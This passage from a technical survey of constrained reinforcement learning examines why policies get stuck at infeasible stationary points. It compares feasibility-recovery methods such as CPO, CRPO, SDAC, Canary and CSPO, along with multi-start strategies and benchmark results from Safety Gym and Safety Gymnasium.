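For example, at p = 0.6 the slope of the cost is −0.72. Suppose d₁ raises p by 0.05, which is predicted to reduce the cost by 0.036, while d₂ lowers p by 0.05 to gain reward. With β = ½, the mixture must reduce the cost by 0.018. The weight on d₁ is then w = 0.75, and p rises by 0.025.

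When p is restricted to the range from 0 to 1, d₁ is zero at p = 0, so the achievable reduction and any fraction of it are also zero. The method checks for this case after solving the first problem. If the stationarity conditions hold and the violation is positive, it stops and returns the point as an infeasible stationary point.

Burke and colleagues mainly wanted to detect infeasibility quickly, since many solvers take a very large number of iterations to recognize an infeasible problem. When d₁ is predicted to reduce the violation only slightly relative to its current size, their method treats this as evidence that it is approaching an infeasible stationary point. It then cuts the objective's weight ρ to at most a constant times the square of the remaining stationarity error. Near such a point, the method therefore focuses almost entirely on minimizing the violation and converges quickly.

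A rule that speeds up convergence to an infeasible stationary point is useful if the problem is infeasible. If feasible points exist elsewhere, the same rule makes the method get stuck sooner, because local information can't distinguish the two cases. The convergence theorem therefore still includes infeasible stationary points among the possible outcomes.

### The recovery step of CPO

Safe reinforcement learning borrows the idea of restoration but usually omits the test at the end. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, each update must stay within a trust region, a set of policies whose action probabilities differ little from the current ones. With one cost, the algorithm chooses the parameter change x that solves

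maximize gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Here g and b are the gradients of the reward and the cost, c is the amount by which the current cost exceeds its limit, and δ sets the size of the trust region. The matrix H measures how strongly a parameter change alters the action probabilities.

The lowest excess that the linear model predicts anywhere in the trust region is

c − √(2δbᵀH⁻¹b).

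If this is positive, no allowed update is predicted to meet the limit. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the recovery step

x = −√(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b,

which gives the largest predicted reduction in cost. A line search shortens the step if necessary.

CPO's theory assumes a feasible starting policy, which guarantees that the idealized update has a solution. The practical algorithm can exceed the cost limit because it relies on approximations and samples, and a trust-region update can overshoot even with exact estimates. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the CPO paper's worst-case bound allows an excess of about 1,400 times the largest expected cost advantage in any state, a measure of how much worse than average the new policy's actions are there. The recovery step is meant to correct overshoots from a policy that was recently feasible.

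In a trap, the recovery step makes matters worse. For the two-action policy with a logit, at p = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the cost gradient is only about 0.012, but the formula divides by the gradient's size, so the step still uses the whole trust region. It lowers the logit by about 1.42, and p falls from 1% to about 0.24%. The expected cost falls slightly, toward 0.4, so the line search does not reject the step. If the cost gradient b is exactly zero, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no direction.

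*Constrained Policy Optimization* also adds a safety margin by changing the cost. In most of its experiments, it adds to each step's cost the estimated probability of soon entering an unsafe state. This smooths costs that would otherwise appear only at failure. It could remove a flat region caused by such sparse costs, but the algorithm can also get stuck at other points that the new cost creates.

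### Switching between reward and cost

Xu, Lang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, dispense with both the multiplier and the constrained subproblem. At each update, their algorithm estimates every cost and applies a simple rule:

- If every cost is at most its limit plus a tolerance η, take one step that raises the reward, and add the current policy to a list.
- Otherwise, pick any cost above that level and take one step that lowers it.

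At the end, the algorithm returns a policy chosen at random from the list. The rule takes effect as soon as a cost exceeds its limit, whereas a multiplier takes time to rise and then fall again.

CRPO has an unusually strong guarantee. For a problem with finitely many states and actions, a separate parameter for every state–action pair and natural policy gradient steps, it approaches the best feasible policy from any starting point. After T updates, the shortfall in reward and the excess cost are both at most of the order

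√(|S||A|) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 √T),

with high probability, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The bound is loose. With 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, bringing it down to 1, in a total that can reach 100, takes about 400 million updates if constants are ignored.

The theorem does not need to assume that traps are absent, because it concerns a single, fully observed environment and natural policy gradient compensates for poor coverage. This compensation helps in the version of the file-format problem where the policy sees its first action and always choosing *b* is a trap for ordinary gradients.

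Suppose the policy starts with a 1% chance of choosing *a* in either state, and each update moves a logit by 0.1 times the difference in cost. After about 50 updates, the probability of choosing *a* again after a first *a* passes 0.6, and from then on choosing *a* first also lowers the expected cost. At the start, the ordinary gradient for the same logit is about 10,000 times smaller.

This works only if the algorithm has accurate estimates of the actions' costs in a state that it reaches in at most 1% of episodes. Xu and colleagues prove their result for the case where every such estimate is accurate, and they let the number of evaluation steps grow with T to make that case likely.

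The second theorem covers two-layer neural networks. It adds an error that shrinks only as m^(−1/8), where m is the network's width, so halving this error takes a network 256 times as wide. It also assumes that a very wide network of this kind can represent the expected costs of every policy. Neither theorem covers a policy that must choose actions with the same probabilities in states it cannot tell apart.

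For the original two-action policy, the switching rule fails, but visibly. At p = 0 the cost is 0.4, so for any tolerance below 0.2 the algorithm takes only cost steps, which leave p at zero. No policy enters the list, so the algorithm as written has nothing to return. Most training code would save the last policy anyway.

### Several constraints at once

If several limits are broken, CRPO lowers one cost at a time and may raise another in the process. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, propose an algorithm called SDAC that handles all the limits in one step. When no policy in the trust region is predicted to meet them, SDAC looks for the smallest parameter change x that satisfies

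b_kᵀx + c_k ≤ 0 for every constraint k,

where "smallest" means the lowest value of ½xᵀHx. The program includes the constraints that already hold, so that repairing one limit does not break another. If x is still too long for the trust region, SDAC shortens it.

For a violated constraint, c_k is the excess plus a small safety margin, capped at √(2δb_kᵀH⁻¹b_k), the largest reduction possible within the trust region. Without this cap, a constraint with a large excess or a differently scaled cost could dominate the direction. If only one constraint matters and the cap applies, the solution is CPO's recovery step.

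The cap also determines what happens in a trap. If the only violated constraint has a zero gradient, its cap is zero and the program requires no reduction, so the step is zero. If two violated constraints have exactly opposite gradients, like the collision and red-light limits of the earlier car, the program has no solution because its conditions require x to point in opposite directions.

Kim and colleagues prove that their method satisfies all constraints in finitely many steps if the trust region is small enough. The theorem assumes that some policy meets every limit with a margin and that the constraints are convex functions of the policy's parameters. They call these assumptions reasonable because research on multi-task learning commonly assumes convexity and smooth gradients. But a feasible problem with convex constraints has no infeasible stationary points. The theorem therefore shows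 that the steps do not interfere with each other when there is a path that reduces the violation, but it does not cover how they behave at an infeasible stationary point.

### A limit on the risk of high costs

A limit on the average cost allows occasional disasters. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead limit the probability ε that an episode's total cost exceeds d. This probability is hard to estimate when it is small, so their method, now called Canary, replaces it with a stricter condition on the mean m and the standard deviation σ of the cost:

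B = (1/ε − 1)σ² − (d − m)² ≤ 0 and m ≤ d.

Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, guarantees that a policy meeting both conditions also meets the risk limit. For ε = 0.02, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below d.

Canary extends CPO's recovery step to three tiers:

1. If some policy in the trust region is predicted to meet both conditions, Canary maximizes the reward subject to them.
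2. If the mean can be brought within its limit but B cannot, it minimizes B while keeping the mean within its limit.
3. If even the mean cannot be brought within its limit, it minimizes the mean.

An algorithm that minimized B first could make the average cost worse, because when the mean m is above d, raising it further increases (d − m)² and so lowers B.

Tangri and Calliess state that no tier guarantees the risk limit. A run may also settle on a policy that violates the algorithm's own condition, which is a stricter substitute for that limit. Every run did so in two of their three environments, although most of those policies still met the risk limit. The second tier follows the gradient of B, and the third follows the gradient of the mean cost, as CPO does. Both B and the mean cost have stationary points, and B can have some that the mean cost does not.

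### Stronger corrections where the cost is flat

The algorithm in *CSPO* keeps the usual multiplier and adds a correction that acts only while the limit is broken. The shortest step that would bring a linearized constraint back to its limit is

x = −(c/‖∇c‖²)∇c,

and its length is c/‖∇c‖. A flat constraint therefore needs a longer step than a steep one with the same excess. CSPO aims to remove a fraction α of the excess and builds this into the multiplier:

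effective multiplier = λ + αc/(‖∇c‖² + κ),

where κ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The published code also clips and smooths the scaling factor.

In the two-action example, with p as the parameter, α = 0.3 and a multiplier that starts at zero, a fast-moving policy would fall to p = 0 under a plain Lagrangian. With CSPO's correction, a run that starts at p = 0.5 stops at about p = 0.415, just above the peak, where the cost is so flat that the correction exactly balances the reward. The policy stays there while the multiplier grows, and once λ passes about 2, p starts to rise toward the feasible region. The correction therefore keeps the run out of the trap, provided that κ is negligible and the clipping does not interfere.

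Below the peak, the correction pushes p down instead of up. It is equally strong at p = 0.35 and p = 0.40, because the cost is equally steep at both points and the excess is the same. At 0.40, the correction pushes p up against the reward's pull, for a net slope of 0.59. At 0.35, it pushes p down in the same direction as the reward, for a net slope of −2.59.

Where the gradient is exactly zero, the correction is also zero, because it is the gradient multiplied by the finite number αc/κ. Only the reward then moves the policy. CSPO's guarantee that the excess shrinks also does not apply there, because it requires the excess to be above a threshold that grows without limit as the gradient vanishes, while the excess stays bounded.

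The paper's broader convergence result is that the violation becomes small if the functions are smooth, their values and gradients are bounded, the multiplier is capped and the step sizes are suitable. This result needs a further assumption, such as the minimum slope discussed earlier. The two-action policy with a logit meets the conditions on the functions, and a strictly feasible policy exists, but when training starts from a low p, the gradient approaches zero while the violation stays close to 0.2.

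### When lowering the cost crowds out the reward

A recovery step that ignores the reward can restore feasibility but leave a policy that earns little. Suppose a delivery robot can wait, drive slowly or drive fast. Waiting earns 0, slow driving earns 1, and neither causes a collision. Fast driving earns 2 and always causes a collision. If the limit is zero collisions, the best feasible policy is always to drive slowly, but a recovery step that only reduces collisions could make the robot wait instead.

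Suppose the robot starts with probabilities of 0.90 for driving fast, 0.09 for waiting and 0.01 for driving slowly. A natural gradient step on the cost makes driving fast less likely and raises the probabilities of the other two actions by the same factor, because both have zero cost. Waiting therefore stays nine times as likely as driving slowly, and the robot approaches a policy that waits 90% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.1.

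With CRPO's rule and a tolerance of zero, the robot would never improve on waiting. A softmax policy always gives fast driving some probability, so the cost is always slightly above its limit and the algorithm never takes a reward step. A positive tolerance solves the problem in this example, but it would not be enough if the robot had to collide a few times while learning to drive slowly, because each attempt would trigger cost steps that push it back toward waiting.

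Burke and colleagues' fraction β suggests another remedy. Applied to a policy update, it would require only part of the achievable cost reduction and leave the rest of the trust region to the reward. With β = ½, the robot gives up half of the predicted reduction but keeps √(1 − ¼), or about 87%, of the step length for shifting probability from waiting to slow driving. For δ = 0.01, the first update changes the probabilities as follows:

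| | Fast | Waiting | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Pure cost reduction | 0.858 | 0.128 | 0.014 |
| Half the cost reduction | 0.879 | 0.098 | 0.024 |

Slow driving becomes more than twice as likely in one update, and collisions still become rarer. But the policy returns to the limit more slowly, which may be unacceptable if it is acting in the real world during training.

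The fraction β makes no difference in the two-action trap. At p = 0 the largest achievable reduction is zero, so the required reduction is also zero for every value of β.

### Which steps can leave a trap?

The policy updates described here differ in length, timing and how they combine constraints, but all of them depend on first-order information about the cost. Multiplying a gradient by a positive definite matrix such as H⁻¹ can change its direction and length, but a zero gradient stays zero, including at a local minimum. IPOPT uses curvature, but it adjusts its equations until the relevant curvature is positive. It uses the result to choose good steps, not to find directions in which the violation has negative curvature.

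| Method | What its feasibility step can overcome | At an infeasible stationary point with zero cost gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Wächter and Biegler (IPOPT) | Steps that become too short, conflict with the objective | Stops and reports local infeasibility |
| Burke and colleagues | Slow recognition of infeasibility | Stops and identifies the point |
| *Constrained Policy Optimization* | A limit out of reach within the trust region | Step undefined |
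| Xu and colleagues (CRPO) | A slow multiplier, and poor coverage if cost estimates are accurate | No movement |
| Kim and colleagues (SDAC) | Several limits out of reach at once | No movement if only one limit is broken |
| Tangri and Calliess (Canary) | A risk limit out of reach within the trust region | No predicted improvement |
| *CSPO* | A slow multiplier, flat stretches of cost | Only the reward moves the policy |

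CRPO's natural gradient is a partial exception. It can move away from a point that is stationary only because the policy never visits the states where it should change. To do so, it needs separate parameters for those states and reliable estimates of what happens in them.

Peaks and saddle points are also less of an obstacle than local minima. Exactly at p = 0.375, sampling error gives the estimated cost gradient a small random value, and CPO's recovery step scales it up to the edge of the trust region. With δ = 0.01, one update moves p by about 0.07. Because the step ignores the reward, p is about as likely to rise toward the feasible region as to fall. An ordinary Lagrangian update at the same point would usually lower p toward the local minimum at p = 0, because doing so increases the reward. Once a policy has settled there, only a large jump would lower its cost, and none of these methods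 has a rule for making one.

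## Does training again from other starting points help?

Training again helps if at least one run starts at a point that leads to a feasible policy. Multi-start methods run a local method from many points, keep the results that satisfy every constraint and choose the best of them. The simplest version is the IPOPT manual's advice to try another starting point. The starting points must differ enough, because runs from similar points tend to reach the same solution.

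### How many starts are enough?

A solution's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a given method ends at that solution. If a fraction q of the possible starts leads to a feasible policy, the probability that n independent starts all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ.

In the two-action example, gradient descent on the cost ends in the trap from any p below 0.375. If each run draws its starting p uniformly between 0 and 1, one run fails with probability 0.375, and five runs all fail with probability 0.375⁵, or about 0.7%.

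The reward makes these odds worse. With a fixed multiplier of 2.5, gradient ascent on the Lagrangian fails from any p below 0.5, so the chance that five starts all fail is about 3%. With a slow multiplier that starts at zero, training ends at p = 0 from every starting point, so restarting doesn't help.

A new start is also less likely to succeed when a policy must avoid several traps at once. Suppose the program handles ten types of file, with a separate probability and limit for each. Gradient descent on the costs then succeeds only if all ten probabilities start above 0.375, which happens 0.9% of the time. Finding such a start would take about 110 attempts on average, or about 12,000 with 20 types of file.

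### Choosing the starting points

The most basic scheme draws points uniformly and runs a full solver from each. Ugray, Lasdon and colleagues (2002), in *Scatter Search and Local NLP Solvers*, call this very inefficient because the solver keeps finding the same solutions. Their program generates candidates by scatter search, which keeps a small population of points and creates new ones near the lines through pairs of them. It evaluates 200 candidates, runs the solver from the best one, and then passes 800 more through two filters:

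- The distance filter rejects candidates too close to a known solution. The cutoff is 75% of the longest distance from which the solver has reached that solution.
- The merit filter rejects candidates whose objective plus penalty exceeds a threshold. The threshold drops to the value of each candidate that passes this filter, and rises after 20 rejections in a row.

On a test function with six local minima, the program ran the solver from only 10 of 1,000 points. The first run started at a stationary point that was not a minimum and stopped there. The second run found the global minimum.

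On 119 of 128 problems with continuous variables, the program came within 1% of the best known value. It found its best result in the first solver run on 80 problems and in the second on another 19. But Ugray and colleagues left out a few problems for which no available solver found a feasible point in 800 runs, so the success rate excludes the cases where feasibility was hardest to reach.

Ugray and colleagues also found that, on the largest problems, two of the solvers often got trapped at infeasible points, almost all of which were local minima of the summed violation. They switched to a third solver for those problems.

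Their filters are not designed to avoid traps. The program stores only feasible solutions, so the distance filter does not stop it from returning to a trap it has already found. The merit filter can even favor a trap. In the two-action example, a penalty weight just above the multiplier of 0.606 gives the trap at p = 0 a score of about −0.88, where lower is better, while the best feasible policy scores −0.11. The feasible policy scores better only when the weight exceeds about 4.45.

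### Moving the starts toward feasibility

Constraint consensus takes little computation and can improve a starting point before a solver runs. Chinneck introduced it in *The Constraint Consensus Method for Finding Approximately Feasible Points in Nonlinear Programs* (2004). For each violated constraint, the method calculates the shortest step that would satisfy a linear approximation of that constraint, the same step that CSPO scales down for its correction. It then averages these steps separately for each variable, using only the violated constraints that contain that variable. It moves by the average and repeats until every remaining step is short enough, progress stops or it reaches its iteration limit. It needs no line search or matrix inversion.

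In *Constraint Consensus Concentration for Identifying Disjoint Feasible Regions in Nonlinear Programs* (2011), Smith, Chinneck and Aitken tested the idea with up to 25 IPOPT runs per model. One version also grouped nearby end points into clusters and ran IPOPT once per cluster. The table gives the number of models for which each version found a feasible point.

| Starting points | 126 smaller models | 59 larger models |
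|---|---|---|
| Random | 113 | 35 |
| Random, then constraint consensus | 122 | 38 |
| Constraint consensus and clustering | 120 | 38 |

Constraint consensus took 1.4% of the total solution time on the smaller models and 0.4% on the larger ones. Clustering mainly saved time, cutting the average solution time for the larger models by 41%. Not every failure was a trap, since Smith and colleagues also limited the solver's running time and thought some of the larger models might have no feasible point.

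The choice of solver can matter more than the details of the method. Chinneck (2007), in *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization*, compared six versions of constraint consensus with five solvers on about 230 models. The success rate was about 70% with SNOPT and 91% with KNITRO, but for any one solver it varied by less than three percentage points between versions.

Constraint consensus follows gradients, so it can also get stuck at an infeasible point. In one of Smith and colleagues' illustrations, with 20 separate feasible regions, 50 starts produced 19 clusters, 16 at feasible regions and 3 at infeasible points that attracted the method. In the two-action example, the dividing line is still p = 0.375, so the method jumps from p = 0.5 to p = 1 and from p = 0.3 to p = 0.

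### Why random seeds are a weak substitute

Reinforcement learning researchers usually repeat a run with several random seeds. A different seed can change the network's initial weights, the actions it samples and the random events in the environment, but it may not change the initial behavior much. Networks with small initial weights often give all actions similar probabilities, so 20 runs with different seeds may start training from nearly identical policies.

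In the two-action example, such runs would all start near p = 0.5. They would all reach p = 1 with a fixed multiplier of 3 and p = 0 with a multiplier of 2, so the 20 results would provide little more information than one.

The problem is worse when every run starts from the same pretrained model. Suppose this model has p = 0.05, and the starting value of p varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. A run would have to start about 16 standard deviations above the mean to pass 0.375, so even a hundred runs would almost certainly all fail.

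Different seeds sometimes lead to very different results. Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a Lagrangian method with five seeds on a robot navigation task with a cost limit of 25. The final cost was 92 ± 105. If 105 is the standard deviation between runs, two runs near 221 and three near 6 would fit these figures. If the runs split this way, training with several seeds produced feasible policies, but the spread alone does not show that the infeasible runs were in traps.

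To make restarts truly different, a team should deliberately vary the policy's initial behavior. Four runs starting at p = 0.05, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95 would include two on the feasible side of the peak. For a larger policy, the team could briefly train each copy to favor different actions, then check that the copies behave differently.

### Choosing a run that only looks feasible

Multi-start training also needs a reliable test of which policies are feasible. Teams estimate a policy's cost from a limited number of episodes, so the estimates are noisy, and choosing the best of many favors runs that were lucky in the test. A similar selection effect makes cost critics underestimate the cost of actions.

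A policy at p = 0 loses the data in 40% of episodes, twice the limit. In a 20-episode test, it has a 5% chance of losing the data four times or fewer, which would make it appear to meet the limit. If a team tests 20 such policies, there is a 65% chance that at least one appears to meet the limit.

Choosing the highest reward among the runs that pass makes this worse. The trapped policy earns a reward of 1, while a feasible policy earns at most 0.110, so the team will choose a trapped policy if even one passes. Suppose each run draws p uniformly, follows the cost gradient and then takes the 20-episode test. The team then has a 9% chance of choosing a trapped policy with five runs and a 32% chance with 20, although extra runs also make it more likely that a feasible policy is available.

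The remedy is to test the chosen policy on episodes that were not used to choose it. With 100 such episodes, a policy at p = 0 has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing feasible. Smaller violations take more data to detect. A policy with a true cost of 0.22 is two standard errors above the limit only after about 1,700 episodes.

If the chosen policy fails, the team may test the next best, but each extra test is another chance for an infeasible policy to pass by luck. The team can allow for this by fixing the number of candidates in advance and dividing the acceptable error between them. For an overall error of 5% and five candidates, each test can have at most a 1% chance of passing an infeasible policy.

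### Starting from a known feasible policy

A team can also start from a policy it has already measured as feasible, such as a hand-written rule or an older system. In the two-action example, this could be the policy that always chooses format a. Suppose CPO starts there with p as its parameter, exact gradients and a trust region large enough not to restrict the steps. The first update lowers p to 0.9, where the cost is 0.184. The second lowers it to about 0.8905, which gives almost exactly the best feasible policy. Neither update breaks the limit, because the cost curve bends downward and so CPO's linear model overestimates the cost.

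A Lagrangian method whose multiplier starts at zero could still converge to a policy that violates its constraints from another starting point. Methods that stay feasible tend to remain in one feasible region. In a problem like Smith and colleagues' example with 20 regions, a method that takes small steps and never breaks a limit cannot move from one region to another. Starting it from several feasible policies would let it reach more regions.

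### Loosening the limit early and tightening it later

Some methods change the cost limit during training instead of the starting point. They start with a higher limit so that the policy can explore, then lower it. This lets the reward guide the early updates, which can help or hurt.

Suppose the limit in the two-action example starts at 0.7, which every policy meets. The reward then moves p to 0 from any starting point, even a feasible one, so the policy is in the trap when the limit returns to 0.2. If format a were faster, so that the reward was p, the same schedule would move a policy from p = 0 over the peak to p = 1, which is feasible.

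*Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds such a schedule to CPO. Its method, ESB-CPO, makes the constraint easier to satisfy by giving an update extra credit for avoiding risky actions in unsafe states, which are those reached after an episode has used up its cost limit. The credit is proportional to α/(1 − α), where α falls from nearly 1 to 0 during training. This factor is 9 at α = 0.9 and about 0.11 at α = 0.1, so the constraint ends up close to CPO's.

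On four simulated robot tasks, ESB-CPO earned at least as much reward as the other constrained methods, and its final costs were within the limit or very close to it. On the two tasks where Xu, Wang and colleagues removed the early loosening, the reward fell and the cost was slightly lower. They aimed to avoid overly cautious policies that earn little reward, and their experiments did not test whether the method could move a policy away from an infeasible stationary point.

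Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization (ACPO) adjusts the cost limit based on training progress. It starts with a generous limit and alternates between two stages. The first maximizes the reward under the current limit. The second minimizes the cost while keeping the reward at the level just reached, and the resulting cost becomes the next limit. If the cost settles above the desired limit, ACPO looks for the nearest policy with a somewhat lower cost and continues from there.

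Ma and colleagues say that this last step helps when a policy is stuck above its limit. In the two-action example, the step would have to move the policy from p = 0 to one with a cost of, say, 0.3. The nearest such policy is at p ≈ 0.826, on the other side of the peak. An exact search would find it, but ACPO uses gradient steps, which would leave the policy at p = 0.

One experiment compared ACPO with four other methods on navigation tasks, using a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. IPO, the interior-point method that ACPO uses for its updates, keeps the limit fixed. The table gives the mean final costs.

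| Task | ACPO | IPO | CPO | Lagrangian | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 26.9 | 27.5 | 27.7 | 21.0 | 30.4 |
| CarCircle1 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 35.1 | 151.6 | 33.2 |
| PointGoal1 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 33.5 | 29.9 |
| PointCircle1 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 12.9 | 92.0 | 109.1 |

ACPO's mean cost was slightly above the limit on two of the four tasks. On PointCircle1 it was far below the limit, but CPO also met the limit there, with a higher reward (32.7 against 27.1).

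The comparison with IPO best isolates the effect of changing the limit, but IPO's mean cost was never more than 3 above the limit. The table therefore has no example of a changing limit lowering the cost of runs that would otherwise have stayed far above 25. The largest violations came from the Lagrangian method and CRPO, which differ from ACPO in other ways besides how they set the limit.

Ma and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot with eight cost limits, and included a version of IPO that tightened its limits on a preset schedule. ACPO earned a normalized reward of 0.93, compared with 0.86 for the preset schedule and 0.85 for fixed limits. Every method met all the limits, so the experiment provides no evidence about escaping traps. A direct test would start ACPO and IPO from the same trapped policy and compare how often each became feasible.

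## How often do trained policies end in violation, and are traps the cause?

In three published comparisons of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, nearly half of the final average costs were above the limit. The causes seem to differ by task. Some runs had not finished learning, and some tests used too few episodes to establish that a violation was real. A few results resemble what a trap would produce, but none of the comparisons includes the measurements needed to confirm one.

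### Safety Gym and Safety Gymnasium

In OpenAI's Safety Gym, which Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei built in 2019, a simulated robot earns reward for progress on a task and incurs a cost when it does something unsafe. A typical cost is 1 for each step the robot spends in a forbidden area. In the Goal task the robot drives to a marked area, in Push it pushes a box there, and in Button it presses the right one of several buttons. The robots include Point, which turns and drives forward or backward, and Car, which steers with two separately driven wheels.

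Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the usual limit is a total cost of 25 per episode. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) kept both settings when it repeated the original setup. At a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a robot exactly at the limit is unsafe for one step in 40.

Safety Gymnasium, which Jiaming Ji and colleagues released in 2023, maintains and extends these tasks. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) used its Circle and velocity tasks. In the Circle task, the robot earns reward by circling quickly but must stay inside a boundary. In the velocity tasks, a hopping or swimming robot must stay below a speed limit. Ji's group also publishes SafePO, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, which is why many papers test new methods against the same code.

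### How often the final cost is above the limit

*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji et al., 2022) compared six algorithms on five simulated robot tasks, with limits between 20 and 103. It averaged results over the last 500 iterations of training and ten seeds. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang et al., 2026) trained five algorithms for 10 million steps on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz et al., 2026) compared six constrained algorithms after one million steps on eight tasks, also with a limit of 25, using five seeds.

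The table counts the average costs above the limit, with one average for each algorithm on each task.

| Comparison | The authors' own methods | Other constrained methods |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 0 of 5 | 17 of 25 |
| Sun and colleagues | 2 of 8 | 19 of 32 |
| Milosevic and colleagues | 5 of 16 | 14 of 32 |

In total, 57 of the 118 averages are above the limit. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, 6 of the 17 violations are less than 10% above the limit. One of Sun and colleagues' entries may be a copying error, because two algorithms have exactly the same reward and cost on CarCircle.

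These counts don't show how often an ordinary project would end in violation. Researchers tend to choose tasks on which the methods perform differently, and they know best how to tune their own method. That may be why each paper's own method did better in all three comparisons.

Most of the violations in Milosevic and colleagues' comparison were in three of the eight tasks. All six algorithms exceeded the limit on CarButton, five did on PointGoal, and four did on PointPush. The other five tasks had four violations in total.

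### Can any policy meet the limit?

One successful run is enough to show that a limit is attainable. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, their own method, CUP, had an average cost below the limit on all five tasks. CUP first improves the reward and then moves the policy back toward the limit. The table shows the final costs on two of the tasks.

| | Swimmer (limit 24.5) | Ant (limit 103) |
|---|---|---|
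| PPO-Lagrangian | 54.91 ± 3.93 | 112.45 ± 15.48 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 49.58 ± 7.46 | 131.07 ± 67.9 |
| CPO | 42.07 ± 3.31 | 120.76 ± 4.80 |
| CUP | 23.31 ± 0.05 | 99.11 ± 0.93 |

PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a Lagrange multiplier to two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO. On Swimmer, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was more than twice the limit, but its reward was only slightly higher than CUP's (35.6 against 33.4). Feasible policies with nearly as much reward therefore existed, but PPO-Lagrangian did not find them.

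CarButton also has feasible policies, but the known ones earn almost no reward. Milosevic and colleagues found a setting of one of their methods that ended with zero cost and zero reward. The best SafePO result they list, after 10 million steps, had a cost of 11.9 and a reward of 0.1. An unconstrained algorithm earned a reward of 26.0.

When the limit is zero, it is harder to tell whether any policy can meet it. Wagner and colleagues trained their own method, SB-TRPO, and ten others with a limit of zero for 20 million steps with five seeds. They report the safety probability, the share of episodes without any violation.

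| Method | Car Circle | Point Goal | Swimmer Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| CPO | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| C-TRPO | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| FOCOPS | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| P3O | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| RCPO | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| PCPO | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
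| CUP | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

On Car Circle and Swimmer Velocity, several methods were safe in nearly every episode, so an impossible limit did not cause the other methods' failures on those tasks. On the Goal and Push tasks, no method was safe in more than 93% of episodes. These policies draw their actions from a normal distribution, which gives every action a nonzero probability, so a cost of exactly zero may be impossible.

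However, random actions are unlikely to explain all of the cost. CPO's average cost on Point Goal was 9.3, and 14% of its episodes contained a violation, so the unsafe episodes had an average cost of about 66. That is far more than a robot would incur by briefly touching a hazard.

### Runs that have not finished

A violating policy may just need more training. In experiments by As and colleagues, CPO trained on three Safety Gym tasks with more obstacles than usual, using five seeds and a constraint limit of 25. It took about 1.5 million steps to satisfy the constraint, as did LAMBDA, which learns a model of its environment. Stopping either method after one million steps would have left a policy that violated the constraint.

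Milosevic and colleagues measured their main results at exactly that point, when CPO had an average cost of 41.0 on CarButton and 32.8 on PointGoal. CPO might have complied half a million steps later, but the setups differ, so we can't infer that it would have.

They did train their own two methods, VT-MPO and AS-SAC, for longer on these tasks. Both make future rewards count for less after each violation, instead of limiting the total cost directly. The table shows how each method's average cost changed.

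| Task and method | 1 million steps | 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| CarButton, VT-MPO | 303 ± 27 | 58.8 ± 9.4 |
| CarButton, AS-SAC | 311 ± 170 | 4.0 ± 9.6 |
| PointGoal, VT-MPO | 59.6 ± 7.9 | 30.3 ± 17.9 |
| PointGoal, AS-SAC | 57.6 ± 8.1 | 23.3 ± 11.4 |

AS-SAC violated the cost limit on CarButton early in training because it learned slowly, not because it was in a trap. After one million steps its cost was 12 times the limit, but after three million steps the standard version averaged a cost of 4.0, well below the limit. The early violation had looked like a trap because the reward was only 0.1, so the policy was not breaking the limit for the sake of reward. Heavier penalties also did not reliably help. In separate runs with a fixed penalty weight λ, a weight of 0.1 brought the cost to zero, while weights of 0.2 and 0.5 left it at 143 and 137.

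The VT-MPO result is less clear. After three million steps, its cost on CarButton was still more than twice the limit and its reward was 0.8. The cost had fallen by four fifths, so it may have kept falling with more training. Another possible cause of the violation is that VT-MPO optimizes something other than the total cost. Milosevic and colleagues derived a condition under which their objective determines the total cost, and found that CarButton does not meet it.

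Even 20 million training steps may be too few. Wagner and colleagues trained SB-TRPO for 125% longer on Point Button, and its reward and safety both kept improving. They report that the other methods had leveled off, so slow learning is a weaker explanation for those methods' violations. It is still possible, because a policy with a vanishing gradient also produces a flat learning curve.

### Oscillation and weak multipliers

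Averaging cost over many iterations helps to rule out oscillation around the limit. On Swimmer, where the limit was 24.5, PPO-Lagrangian's cost averaged 54.91 over 500 iterations and ten seeds. If the cost had swung evenly around the limit, the average would have been close to 24.5. Oscillation is more plausible for FOCOPS, a simplified relative of CPO, which averaged 26.54 ± 4.16 on the same task.

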